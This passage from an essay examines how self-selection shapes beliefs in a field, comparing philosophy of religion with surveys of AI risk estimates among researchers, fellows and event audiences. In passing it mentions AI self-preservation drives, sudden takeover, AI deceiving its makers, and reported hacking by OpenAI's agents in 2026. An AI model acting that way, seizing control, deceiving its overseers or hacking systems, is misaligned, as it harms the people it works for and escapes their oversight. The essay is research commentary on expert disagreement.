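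Eighteen percent reported little or no change in their beliefs. Another 16.5% said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and 15.8% said theirs had become less extreme. Seventeen people (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates, and 13 (9.4%) had gone the other way. Most of the rest had histories too complicated to classify.

De Cruz points out that 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics were former believers, a significantly larger share than the 11 of 85 theists who were former nonbelievers. At first sight, this suggests that philosophy mostly weakens faith. She thinks the difference arises because the field attracts people to whom religion matters, and they are more likely to have had a religious background. Apologetics Journal (2021), a blog that argues for Christianity, objects that most respondents were theists to begin with, so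 more of them had a faith to lose. To measure how often people changed sides, we have to divide by the number who started on each side. De Cruz's counts allow this for the 118 respondents who are now theists, atheists or agnostics.

| | Former or present believers who started as believers | People who started as nonbelievers |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 86 | 32 |
| Changed sides | 12 (14%) | 11 (34%) |
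| Stayed | 74 | 21 |

Counted this way, nonbelievers were more than twice as likely as believers to change sides. But far more people started as believers, so the numbers switching in each direction were nearly equal. Theists made up 73% of the group at the start and 72% at the end.

This is strong evidence that selection explains most of the skew. If specialists had started out with the same views as other philosophers, about 13% of them theists, and the arguments had raised that share to 70%, roughly four in five theist specialists would be converts. In De Cruz's survey, 13% of theist specialists were converts.

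De Cruz warns that her data rest on self-report. People often don't know what has influenced them, and philosophers like to think argument guides them, so she expects the replies to understate upbringing and other influences that have no bearing on whether God exists. Correcting for this would strengthen the case for selection. The table also simplifies people's histories. It leaves out 21 people and counts each person as having changed sides once or never, though one respondent described going from agnosticism to atheism and back, then briefly to theism, and finally to a different kind of atheism.

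A more serious problem is that the survey reached only philosophers who were still in the field, and nonbelievers who found the arguments poor had little reason to stay. If another 40 nonbelievers had started to specialise and then left unconvinced, the share of nonbelievers who converted would fall from 34% to 15%, about the same as the share of believers who lost their faith. This is the filter Trammell described, in which people who reject the early arguments never hear the later ones. Kraay mentions one fairly public departure of this kind, and adds that jobs in the field are scarce and many secular departments are hostile to it. Advisers routinely tell graduate students to play down their interest. Someone only mildly curious about God will probably take that advice, while someone whose faith depends on the answer may persist.

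A field could also affect its members' beliefs without moving their average. Most philosophers are atheists, and if studying other branches of philosophy tends to erode faith, specialising in religion may preserve it. De Cruz surveyed only specialists, so she had no comparison group of believers who went into ethics or logic. Among people who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020, the share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7%, which suggests that any such erosion happens early in a career.

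### Perhaps the specialists know better

Specialists have read the arguments and most other philosophers haven't, so the specialists' verdict may be better informed. Reflections on What Matters' *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* makes this case, noting that a leading philosopher of language may have had little or no sustained contact with arguments about God, so counting his vote alongside a specialist's mixes two different kinds of opinion. In most subjects, people defer to those who have studied the question longest.

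*Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey*, a post by the blogger exapologist, summarised the debate that followed the survey of 802 respondents. Philosophers asked whether atheist specialists should become less confident when they learn that most of their colleagues disagree, and whether outsiders should defer to the majority. The main reply was that self-selection and biased assessment could produce that majority whether or not its view is true.

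De Cruz moved partway towards the expertise reading. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), she first attributed her results mainly to confirmation bias, with each side favouring its own arguments. After a colleague analysed the arguments one by one, she concluded that specialising made a difference too. Some respondents' histories in her later survey fit this. One atheist studied many arguments on both sides, decided his first impression of them had been too simple, and came to believe in God. He knew about the danger of polarisation and said he kept rechecking. But another respondent, who was also following the arguments, was a theist until he read David Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year at university.

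The case for the expertise reading would be stronger if specialists judged arguments more fairly than other people do. Tobia found that specialising in philosophy of religion or theology made no significant difference to how much people favoured the argument on their own side. His sample was too small to rule out that specialists are fairer, but his results give no sign that they are.

Suspicion of the specialists can also go too far. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols have argued that the field is full of cognitive bias because its members are clever, emotionally invested and sure of their views beforehand. As evidence they cite philosophers who assert that people can know God without proof, and that sin explains why others don't. Kraay replies that such claims may seem incredible to nonbelievers without being reckless, and that Draper and Nichols should have engaged with the reasons given for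 them. This reply is fair, since a motive for reaching a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, and atheist specialists have motives too.

Bourget and Chalmers see some case for giving specialists' views extra weight if specialising shaped those views, and less of a case if the views led them to specialise. They say their own data don't show which happened, but De Cruz's data suggest that most theist specialists believed before they specialised. An outsider should therefore learn much less from the 78% than she would if specialists had entered the field undecided. The third or so of nonbelievers who changed sides are more informative, but there are only 11 of them, and nobody knows how many others left.

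De Cruz thinks that learning they entered the field because of a Christian upbringing doesn't give specialists a reason to doubt their philosophical views, unless there is independent reason to think that such an upbringing makes people worse at philosophy. But she warns that specialists surrounded by people like themselves may wrongly believe that the wider profession agrees with them.

She is more worried that members with similar backgrounds leave whole families of views unexamined. She compares this to a puzzle book that offers three possible answers. A reader weighs them and picks one, then finds that pages are missing and the book originally offered thirty answers. The reader should become less confident, however fairly she judged the three. Philosophers of religion have written a great deal about Christian theism and scientific naturalism, and far less about polytheism or Jain ideas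 of the soul.

### What carries over to AI risk

Philosophy of religion shows that a field can become very lopsided without any requirement to believe, because people's own choices about what to study are enough. The result is also easy to misread. The same 139 replies can look like evidence that the arguments destroy faith if one groups people by the view they ended with, or that the arguments create faith if one groups them by the view they started with. AI safety programmes that survey only their graduates face the same problem.

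De Cruz's point about the puzzle book applies here too. Entrants who all read the same syllabus may carefully weigh its account of how AI could go wrong but never consider others. This can happen even if their average risk estimate is about right, since two groups with the same estimate can have very different dangers in mind.

The size of the skew in philosophy of religion probably doesn't carry over to AI risk. Upbringing or religious identity brought 44% of De Cruz's respondents to their subject, and hardly anyone grows up in a family that believes AI will end humanity. Fields with no such tradition may be a better guide. Decision theorists, for example, favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem more than other philosophers do. In that puzzle, one chooses between taking one box or two after a reliable predictor has guessed the choice, and people rarely get a view on it from their upbringing.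 Bourget and Chalmers list this among the next largest specialist effects, well behind those in philosophy of religion. So a field may lean one way without religious influence, though by much less.

People who work on AI risk can still develop something like a religious identity, because their friends, employers and sense of purpose may come to depend on the belief that the danger is serious. For most people that happens after they join, so it would count as a treatment effect. Philosophy of religion offers few jobs, whereas AI safety programmes offer stipends, grants and a route to well-paid research, which will attract some people who care little about the question. That should bring in more doubters, although some may keep quiet about their doubts on the application form.

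It is also less clear who the specialists on AI risk are. Few philosophers outside philosophy of religion specialize in arguments about God, but many machine learning researchers outside AI safety know a lot about what AI systems can do and how they fail, which is part of what anyone needs to know to estimate the risk. Outsiders therefore have less reason to treat people in AI safety as the only informed group, and almost no reason to dismiss a doubter with long experience building these systems as uninformed.

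The largest difference is that new evidence about AI risk appears every month, while philosophers of religion mostly argue from facts that both sides have known for centuries. Companies release more capable systems, testers publish what those systems did, and incidents such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 give doubters and believers something new to explain.

New evidence alone doesn't remove a selection effect. Suppose each month's news multiplied everyone's odds of catastrophe by 1.2 for two years. Someone who started at 1% would end at 45%, and someone who started at 40% would end at 98%, so the gap between them would grow in percentage points. But the doubter's estimate would now be high enough for the arguments to change what she does, so she would have a new reason to read them. In the example of engagement as a decision, that threshold was 20% for Ana. If the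 news instead divided everyone's odds by 1.2 each month, the person who started at 40% would fall below 1% and have a reason to leave.

In either case the evidence changes who thinks the question is worth their time, so the field's membership can shift in a way that it hasn't in philosophy of religion. The speed of that shift depends on whether people outside the field hear the evidence and whether people inside it are willing to leave. Someone who has spent five years building a career on the danger may find it harder to leave than the arithmetic suggests. Monthly news also can't settle the central claim, because if a catastrophe comes, nobody will be able to use it as evidence.

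## What does the evidence on AI risk beliefs show?

De Cruz could estimate how much of the skew in philosophy of religion came from selection because she had asked specialists what they believed when they started. Most research on AI risk records only what people believe now and how much they know. It tends to find that people who have engaged with the arguments worry more, which could be because people who already believe them seek them out or because the arguments persuade people. A few smaller studies can separate these explanations a little better, because the researchers chose what people read or asked for their risk estimates twice.

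### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is shorthand for a person's risk estimate.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied.

Respondents said how well they knew four AI safety ideas, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Another was scalable oversight, methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

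People who knew about AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence and scalable oversight were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Among people who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

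A correlation of −.23 is modest. If both ratings followed a bell curve, a screen that admitted the half of respondents more familiar with the terms would pass 57% of the half less inclined to call the risks overstated and 43% of the half more inclined to. A fellowship that tested applicants' familiarity with these terms would therefore favor the first group, but far less than the invented reading test in the first example, which passed 75% of people with high estimates and 25% of people with low ones.

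Much of the correlation may also come from a handful of respondents. Field split the answers by occupation.

| Mean agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
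| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or at most about ten people. Suppose they also rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else on a scale from 0 to 4, and that these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. The gap between this small group and the rest would then produce a correlation of about −.19, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

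Most of these safety researchers had taken part in ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and Field ran the survey as an ERA fellow. Their answers are therefore a small sample of entrants' views, and they lean as heavily towards concern as we would expect from the argument about screens. But Field surveyed them after they had joined, so the answers can't show what they thought when they applied.

Knowing a field's terms is also an imperfect sign of having come across its arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed with nearly the same idea, that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some respondents who seemed unfamiliar with the case for AI risk may have come across it under another name.

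### Researchers who have thought about it more

AI Impacts has surveyed many more people. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four editions of the survey, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest. In the 2023 edition, researchers who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2022 and 2023 editions and found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. This suggests that higher estimates go with attention to the question rather than general experience of the field.

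AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports the answers for all respondents together, so they show how widely researchers disagree but not whether those who had thought longest gave the highest figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less.

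The 2024 answers are also evidence against a simple version of the argument, that a high estimate leads people to engage. About half the respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. But Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two studies used different samples and methods, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that many researchers think a catastrophe is fairly likely and spend their time on something else. Similarly, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though most barely knew the ideas that safety researchers use to discuss them.

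Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 edition and received 2,052 responses, from which it removed people it had invited by mistake. The rule from the fellowship example applies here, with response rates in place of pass rates. If 12.8% of the researchers with estimates of at least 10% replied, compared with 8.5% of the others, the 51% who gave such an estimate would correspond to about 41% of everyone invited. If researchers with lower estimates had instead been more likely to reply by the same factor, the share among everyone invited would be 61%.

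According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and answers to the various wordings were close. This rules out a skew from people uninterested in extinction skipping those questions, but people who never started the survey could still differ from those who did. AI Impacts also thinks the latest edition underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from.

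### Different histories, same result

Even if everyone responded, a survey that asks people only once couldn't separate selection from treatment. Suppose researchers who have thought hard about AI risk give an average estimate of 20%, and everyone else gives 10%. Thinking about the risk may have raised the researchers' estimates, people with higher estimates may have been more likely to think hard about it, or both.

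| What happened to the people who thought hard | Their average before | Their average now |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments persuaded them | 10% | 20% |
| They were already worried, and the arguments changed nothing | 20% | 20% |
| They were already worried, and found the arguments weaker than expected | 30% | 20% |

In the last row, engaging with the arguments lowers people's estimates. A survey would still find that engaged people gave estimates twice as high as everyone else's, so a reader might conclude that the arguments are persuasive.

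Field leans towards the explanation in the first row, suggesting that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, teaching people the concepts would make them more concerned. But the engagement model predicts the same correlation if doubters stopped reading early, and teaching them might then change little.

Field suspects that unworried people haven't read enough about safety, but AI researchers often give the opposite explanation. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Both explanations are claims about a treatment effect, since they imply that better information would change people's minds, but neither survey tested that.

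Comparisons between professions are also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 people who specialise in existential risk generally. The specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and with only 15 of them, the plausible range for their median runs from 1.9% to 14%.

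### When researchers choose what people read

Experimenters can avoid self-selection by deciding who reads an argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey in which members of the American public estimated the risk, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and then estimated the risk again. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. The researchers call it a "small and scrappy poll" and say they didn't check it carefully for errors.

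In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. Among 500 people, that is roughly 100 increases and 75 decreases. If the arguments had no effect and people changed their estimates at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15, so the evidence that the arguments raised anyone's estimate is fairly weak. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, from 24%.

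The thousand-person example assumed that reading the material multiplied everyone's odds by 5. A rise from 24% to 25.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.07. If reading the material had that effect in the example, the engagers' average would rise from 17.2% to 18.0%, and selection would account for almost all of the gap between them and the original thousand, who averaged 7.6%. A paragraph is much less than a course, though, and a course would probably multiply people's odds by more than 1.07.

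One of the eleven arguments was a control. The survey introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was also the third worst at raising risk estimates. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. The earlier model of repeated rounds assumed that people respond to an argument's true strength plus some error. If the error is this large, who continues past the first round will depend mostly on chance and on people's existing beliefs and dispositions.

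The material presented with the argument mattered more. In the first round of 40 participants, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. A commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel the effect or reverse it. So two courses could teach the same case for AI risk but move their participants in opposite directions, depending on whether the syllabus ends with the objection or the reply.

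The argument from expert opinion, which told people that experts give a substantial chance, such as 5%, of human extinction, was the least effective at raising estimates. Half of the participants had started at 11% or higher, so another commenter proposed that they had overstated their real views and then moved towards the experts' number. If that is right, some of the estimates people give when they first encounter the question are barely opinions, and a programme that asked applicants for a figure would partly measure how they react to the form. AI Impacts also found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons marked with ranges, perhaps because buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable.

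Field also assigned readings at random, this time to people with a background in machine learning. Some read an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about how hard it is to give machines the right goals. Others read Bill Joy's warning about powerful technologies or Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future AI scenario. A comparison group read a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

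After reading, concern rose slightly on average, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance, and the alarming scenario had much the same effect as the news article. Field takes this as a sign that worldviews are settled and hard to shift. The small sample may also explain it, since only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that size can't reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a full point on the five-point scale for the "overstated" question. Asking people twice makes the test more sensitive than this, but a text that takes under five minutes is unlikely to move researchers that far.

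Some of their comments suggest what objections they had to the arguments. One respondent said the reading extrapolated naively from a graph and compared this to expecting transistors to shrink forever. She objected to a specific step in the argument. A single short reading tests only her first reaction, so it can't show whether the full case, including a reply to her objection, would persuade her.

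### Weeks with the other side's case

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer test in 2023 and described it the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Twenty-two people who disagreed about the danger spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The concerned group consisted of specialists, whose median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200.

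Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions that would be settled within a few years and whose answers ought to change people's minds. The institute estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

This is the strongest evidence here that engagement alone doesn't produce high estimates. If people believed in the danger mainly because they had studied the arguments, weeks of study should have made the sceptics noticeably more worried, but it didn't. The concerned participants didn't become much less worried either, although they heard the opposing case at equal length. The initial gap remained, which fits the view that people's starting points explain most of the difference between those inside the field and those outside it.

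However, the institute chose people because they already disagreed strongly, and the engagement model implies that people with firm views have the least to gain from reading. An undecided programmer might respond very differently. Superforecasters have also built their reputations on resisting dramatic predictions, and 22 people is a small group to generalise from.

The two groups were closer on other questions. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction. So much of their disagreement was about speed. A fellowship that asked applicants about the long run might not notice a difference between the groups that would be clear if it asked only about this century.

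### People who chose to come

In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience had chosen to come and hear his case. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions at the end.

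Of about 180 people who came, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and 89 people's answers could be matched. Among those 89, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 16.2%, so the audience was already 34 points higher before Soares spoke, and it rose another 6 points afterwards. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole 34-point gap, because Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which would raise their estimates.

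The same pattern appears on a question worded identically across surveys. It asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters polled in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, though there had been little room for an increase.

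People who disagree with the CAIS statement on AI don't always think the risk of extinction is low. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed why some Americans rejected it, and only 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many argued that other threats were more imminent. An organisation that used the statement to test applicants' concern would turn away some people who accept that the danger is real.

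*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also breaks the changes down by how much people had already heard about the subject. The table has no separate row for the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
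| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most, as we would expect if the others had already heard most of the arguments. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, so it could easily be chance. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. On the engagement model, someone who leaves a talk with a higher estimate and more confidence in it has less reason to read the arguments against it.

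Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship to their estimates, whereas in Field's survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, engaged people were more worried. The difference may arise because the audience chose to attend. Someone who knows little about AI risk but spends an evening hearing the case that everyone will die is probably already anxious about it, while someone who knows the subject well might come out of professional interest. The two can then have similar estimates, even though in the wider population the more knowledgeable person would be more worried. Similarly, a programme that finds no link between reading and belief among its own entrants can't conclude that its screen is neutral, because people who knew little and doubted the danger may never have applied.

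After the event, the relationship had become negative, and the people who knew most gave lower estimates than the rest. The familiar attendees had hardly changed their estimates, while the newcomers' estimates had risen past theirs in about an hour. Someone who surveyed the audience only afterward might have concluded that studying AI risk makes people less worried about it.

Some of the rise may not reflect real changes of mind. People who have just heard a talk may feel pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker is also one of the researchers. The analysis leaves out 40 people who answered only before the talk, some of whom may have left early because they found the talk unconvincing. The researchers acknowledge that attendees chose to come, and that one event with one speaker may not represent others.

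### Entrants before they joined

A course or fellowship could ask the Harvard questions of everyone who applies and everyone who finishes, but none of the studies above did this. Field's safety researchers gave their views once, after they had joined, and the Harvard audience wasn't applying for anything. BlueDot Impact's review of its rejected applicants didn't compare risk estimates. So the central claim about screens, that they pass believers at higher rates than equally able doubters, remains untested on actual applicants.

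In the studies, worried people were overrepresented among those who turned up to hear the arguments, and the assigned readings had effects too small to account for that. An AI safety course will probably attract applicants with unusually high estimates of the risk, even if its application form is neutral. Its organisers can't infer how high those estimates will be from the audience at a bookshop talk with an alarming title, because a technical course that leads to a job will attract different people.

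The incidents of 2026, such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents that summer, could have changed that crowd. But AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, and the Harvard audience met in March 2026, so neither can show a response to the summer's events. The AI Impacts results were more than 18 months old when newspapers reported them that autumn amid coverage of the incidents.

Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system will pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% said slower progress would make them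 most optimistic. With only 103 respondents, the October figure could be off by more than nine points in either direction, so the difference may be only sampling error. The questions also differed, and all of the respondents were already AI researchers.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that those who foresee an AI takeover had gone from quite worried to openly alarmed, and that some previously sceptical observers had partly changed their view. This is a reporter's impression, without numbers. It also concerns people who were already working in the field or watching it, so the change in their estimates is a treatment effect of the news.

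New evidence also persuaded some people more than others. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic had redacted the most important data. One sceptic of a runaway acceleration wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had recently said that some evidence naively pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

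If applicants' estimates did rise after the summer, programmes might be attracting people who were always worried and had now decided to act, or former doubters whom the news had persuaded. An applicant who gave an estimate of 15% in October might have given 2% in June. A fellowship that asked her only in October would count her among the worried without knowing that she had recently been a doubter.

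## When is a skew in entrants' estimates a fault?

Suppose a fellowship in AI safety asked every applicant for a risk estimate and found that it admitted people with high estimates three times as often as equally able people with low ones. Its organisers might still deny that anything had gone wrong, saying that good reasoners accept good arguments, that people do better work on a danger they believe in, that nobody stopped the doubters from applying, or that the rest of the AI industry leans towards low estimates.

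### Shouldn't good reasoners accept good arguments?

A medical school that tests applicants' knowledge of biology will admit few people who reject evolution, and hardly anyone thinks it should correct for that. An organiser in AI safety can similarly argue that if the case for serious risk is sound, careful people will accept it more often than careless ones, so a screen for careful reasoning should produce some skew. Such a screen could still be neutral, because neutrality is judged by comparing people of equal ability.

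The argument works for evolution because biologists can point to evidence that doesn't depend on who gets into medical school. People still dispute whether the case for AI risk is sound, and the organiser has to assume that it is before she can call the skew deserved. Someone who thinks the case is unsound could use the same reasoning to conclude that a good screen should admit mostly doubters.

Suppose half of all applicants reason carefully. If the case for AI risk is sound, 60% of the careful applicants and 40% of the careless ones accept it. If it is unsound, the figures are reversed. Half of all applicants accept the case either way, so you can't tell from their share whether it is sound. A perfect screen for careful reasoning would admit 60% believers if the case is sound and 40% if it isn't. If 75% of entrants are believers, that is 25 points more than among applicants, and selection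 for careful reasoning explains at most 10 of those points.

Skill could explain the whole skew if it made a much larger difference, so that nearly all careful people accepted a sound case. But then people with proven skill in other areas should mostly accept it too. An organiser could check this by testing reasoning on problems unrelated to AI, such as finding an error in a proof or forecasting events within a year. If people who did well had higher risk estimates before taking any course, some of the skew would be justified.

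The closest existing evidence counts against this defence. Superforecasters have proven skill at prediction, yet in the study by Karger and colleagues they put the risk of extinction far lower than AI experts did. This doesn't refute the defence, because skill at forecasting next year's events may not carry over to a question about 2100. Superforecasters may also be a selected group, since one who became very worried about AI might have left forecasting to work on it.

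### Motivation and the freedom to stay away

People tend to work harder on problems they think are real, so a small non-profit has a good reason to prefer applicants who care about AI risk. But applicants can care about the risk without thinking it is high. Some tasks also suit doubters better. For example, a doubter may be more motivated to check the case for AI risk, because people look harder for faults in arguments they disagree with.

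Wanting motivated people also justifies only the decision to select them. A company may sell more vacuum cleaners if it hires people who love them, but a shopper wouldn't treat the sales team's enthusiasm as evidence of quality. Similarly, a fellowship can have good reasons to choose believers in AI risk, but their agreement may still be weak evidence of the danger.

Doubters who never apply have not been turned away, and perhaps nobody has treated them unfairly. But whether a field treats people fairly is a separate question from whether a wider range of views would improve its work. A Scientific American article on social psychology, where conservatives are scarce, considers both. It first discusses whether the imbalance comes from bias or from something more benign, such as self-selection, and then whether more political diversity would improve the science whatever the cause.

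People may also decide not to apply because of how they expect a field to treat them. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, a paper led by Jose Duarte, attributes the shortage of non-liberals in that field to self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. An engineer who expects colleagues in AI safety to treat her doubts as ignorance may stay away for that reason. Her decision is voluntary, but the organisers could have influenced it.

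Some people close to the field accept that its members are self-selected and still think they know the most. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and many of its members work on AI risk. In *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea*, a discussion on the movement's forum, one participant says effective altruists and their allies are the leading experts on AI risk almost "by default", because others have thought about it so much less, but regrets the biases that come with this. Another points out that someone who considers AI risk bad science fiction won't join the movement. Both can be right, in which case an outsider has to learn from the best-informed group while allowing for how it formed.

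### Do opposite skews cancel out?

People who think advanced AI might kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave AI companies with staff whose risk estimates are unusually low. The gap between industry and safety researchers in Field's survey fits this idea, but Field asked them after they had chosen their jobs.

The people who warn about AI risk and the people who build AI overlap. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many of those who issue the warnings also research and build these systems day to day. Many of Anthropic's safety fellows go on to work for the company.

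Selection for belief in fast progress may even raise risk estimates among people who build AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people tend to enter the field because they expect fast progress, so their predictions of when powerful AI will arrive are probably too early. People who expect fast progress don't necessarily expect a good outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk much higher if progress is rapid.

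Even equal and opposite skews would cancel only for someone who heard from both sides equally. Suppose that 200 equally able people consider working in AI, and that half of them put the risk at 30% and half at 2%, for an average of 16%. Safety programmes take 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, so their average is 23%. AI companies take 20 and 60, so theirs is 9%. The midpoint of those two averages is 16%, the same as the average for all 200 people. But if four out of five estimates that a newspaper reader sees come from safety researchers, the estimates she sees will average about 20%.

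AI Impacts makes the same point about predictions of when AI will arrive. In its view, optimists gathering in one group bias the overall picture only if some groups make more predictions than others, and some do. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted researchers in AI or AGI. Balance across the industry also doesn't bring the missing doubters into a fellowship's discussions.

### Three harms to keep apart

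A skew among entrants can mislead outsiders, who may take the field's agreement as independent evidence that the risk is high. It can leave errors uncorrected, because few people in the field look for them, and it can narrow the research, because people who share assumptions tend to ask the same questions.

Errors can survive even among honest and rigorous colleagues. In the Daily Nous post *The Personal Value of Conversations Across Serious Disagreement*, a philosopher writes that people who broadly agree with her give robust criticism but rarely raise the toughest objections. She puts this down to their having less sympathy for the opposing view, which makes them less likely to defend it, and not to a lack of rigour.

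Suppose a field of 20 researchers relies on a mistaken argument. Each believer has a 2% chance of spotting the mistake, and each doubter has a 20% chance because she is looking for one. If all 20 are believers, the chance that anyone spots it is 33%. If five are doubters, it is 76%, and if ten are, it is 91%. The first five doubters add 43 points and the next five only 15, so a field can get most of the benefit without an even split. This assumes that colleagues listen when a doubter finds something.

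The third harm is harder for people in the field to see. According to Duarte's team, a lack of political diversity can build liberal values into social psychologists' research questions and steer researchers away from important topics with unwelcome answers. AI safety researchers who assume that advanced systems will deceive their makers may likewise study how to catch deception and never ask whether ordinary product testing would already catch it.

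Suppose now that the field's majority estimate is correct. An outsider who adopted it because so many experts agreed would have the right figure for a poor reason, but this would do her no harm. The other two harms would remain. A field can correctly estimate the risk at 20% and still make mistakes about what would reduce it, and those mistakes would be as hard to notice as before.

The narrowed agenda would do the most damage. Suppose 15 of those 20 points come from people gradually handing over control to AI and five from a sudden takeover, and that enough research on either danger would halve it. A field that worked only on sudden takeovers would reduce the total risk to 17.5%, even if everyone in it had estimated the original total correctly, while one that worked on the gradual danger would reduce it to 12.5%.

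### How can an outsider choose between experts?

Philosophers of expertise have studied misleading agreement more closely than the other harms. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust when she can't judge the subject herself. He suggests five kinds of evidence she could use, and self-selection affects almost all of them.

| Evidence | Difficulty when a field selects its own members |
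|---|---|
| One expert rebuts the other's points and the other can't reply | The doubters who might have replied may have left early |
| Other experts agree | Agreement may have helped them get in |
| Credentials and ratings | People inside the field award them |
| Interests and biases | Both sides may have careers at stake |
| Past record of being right | Selection matters little here, but nobody has a record on human extinction |

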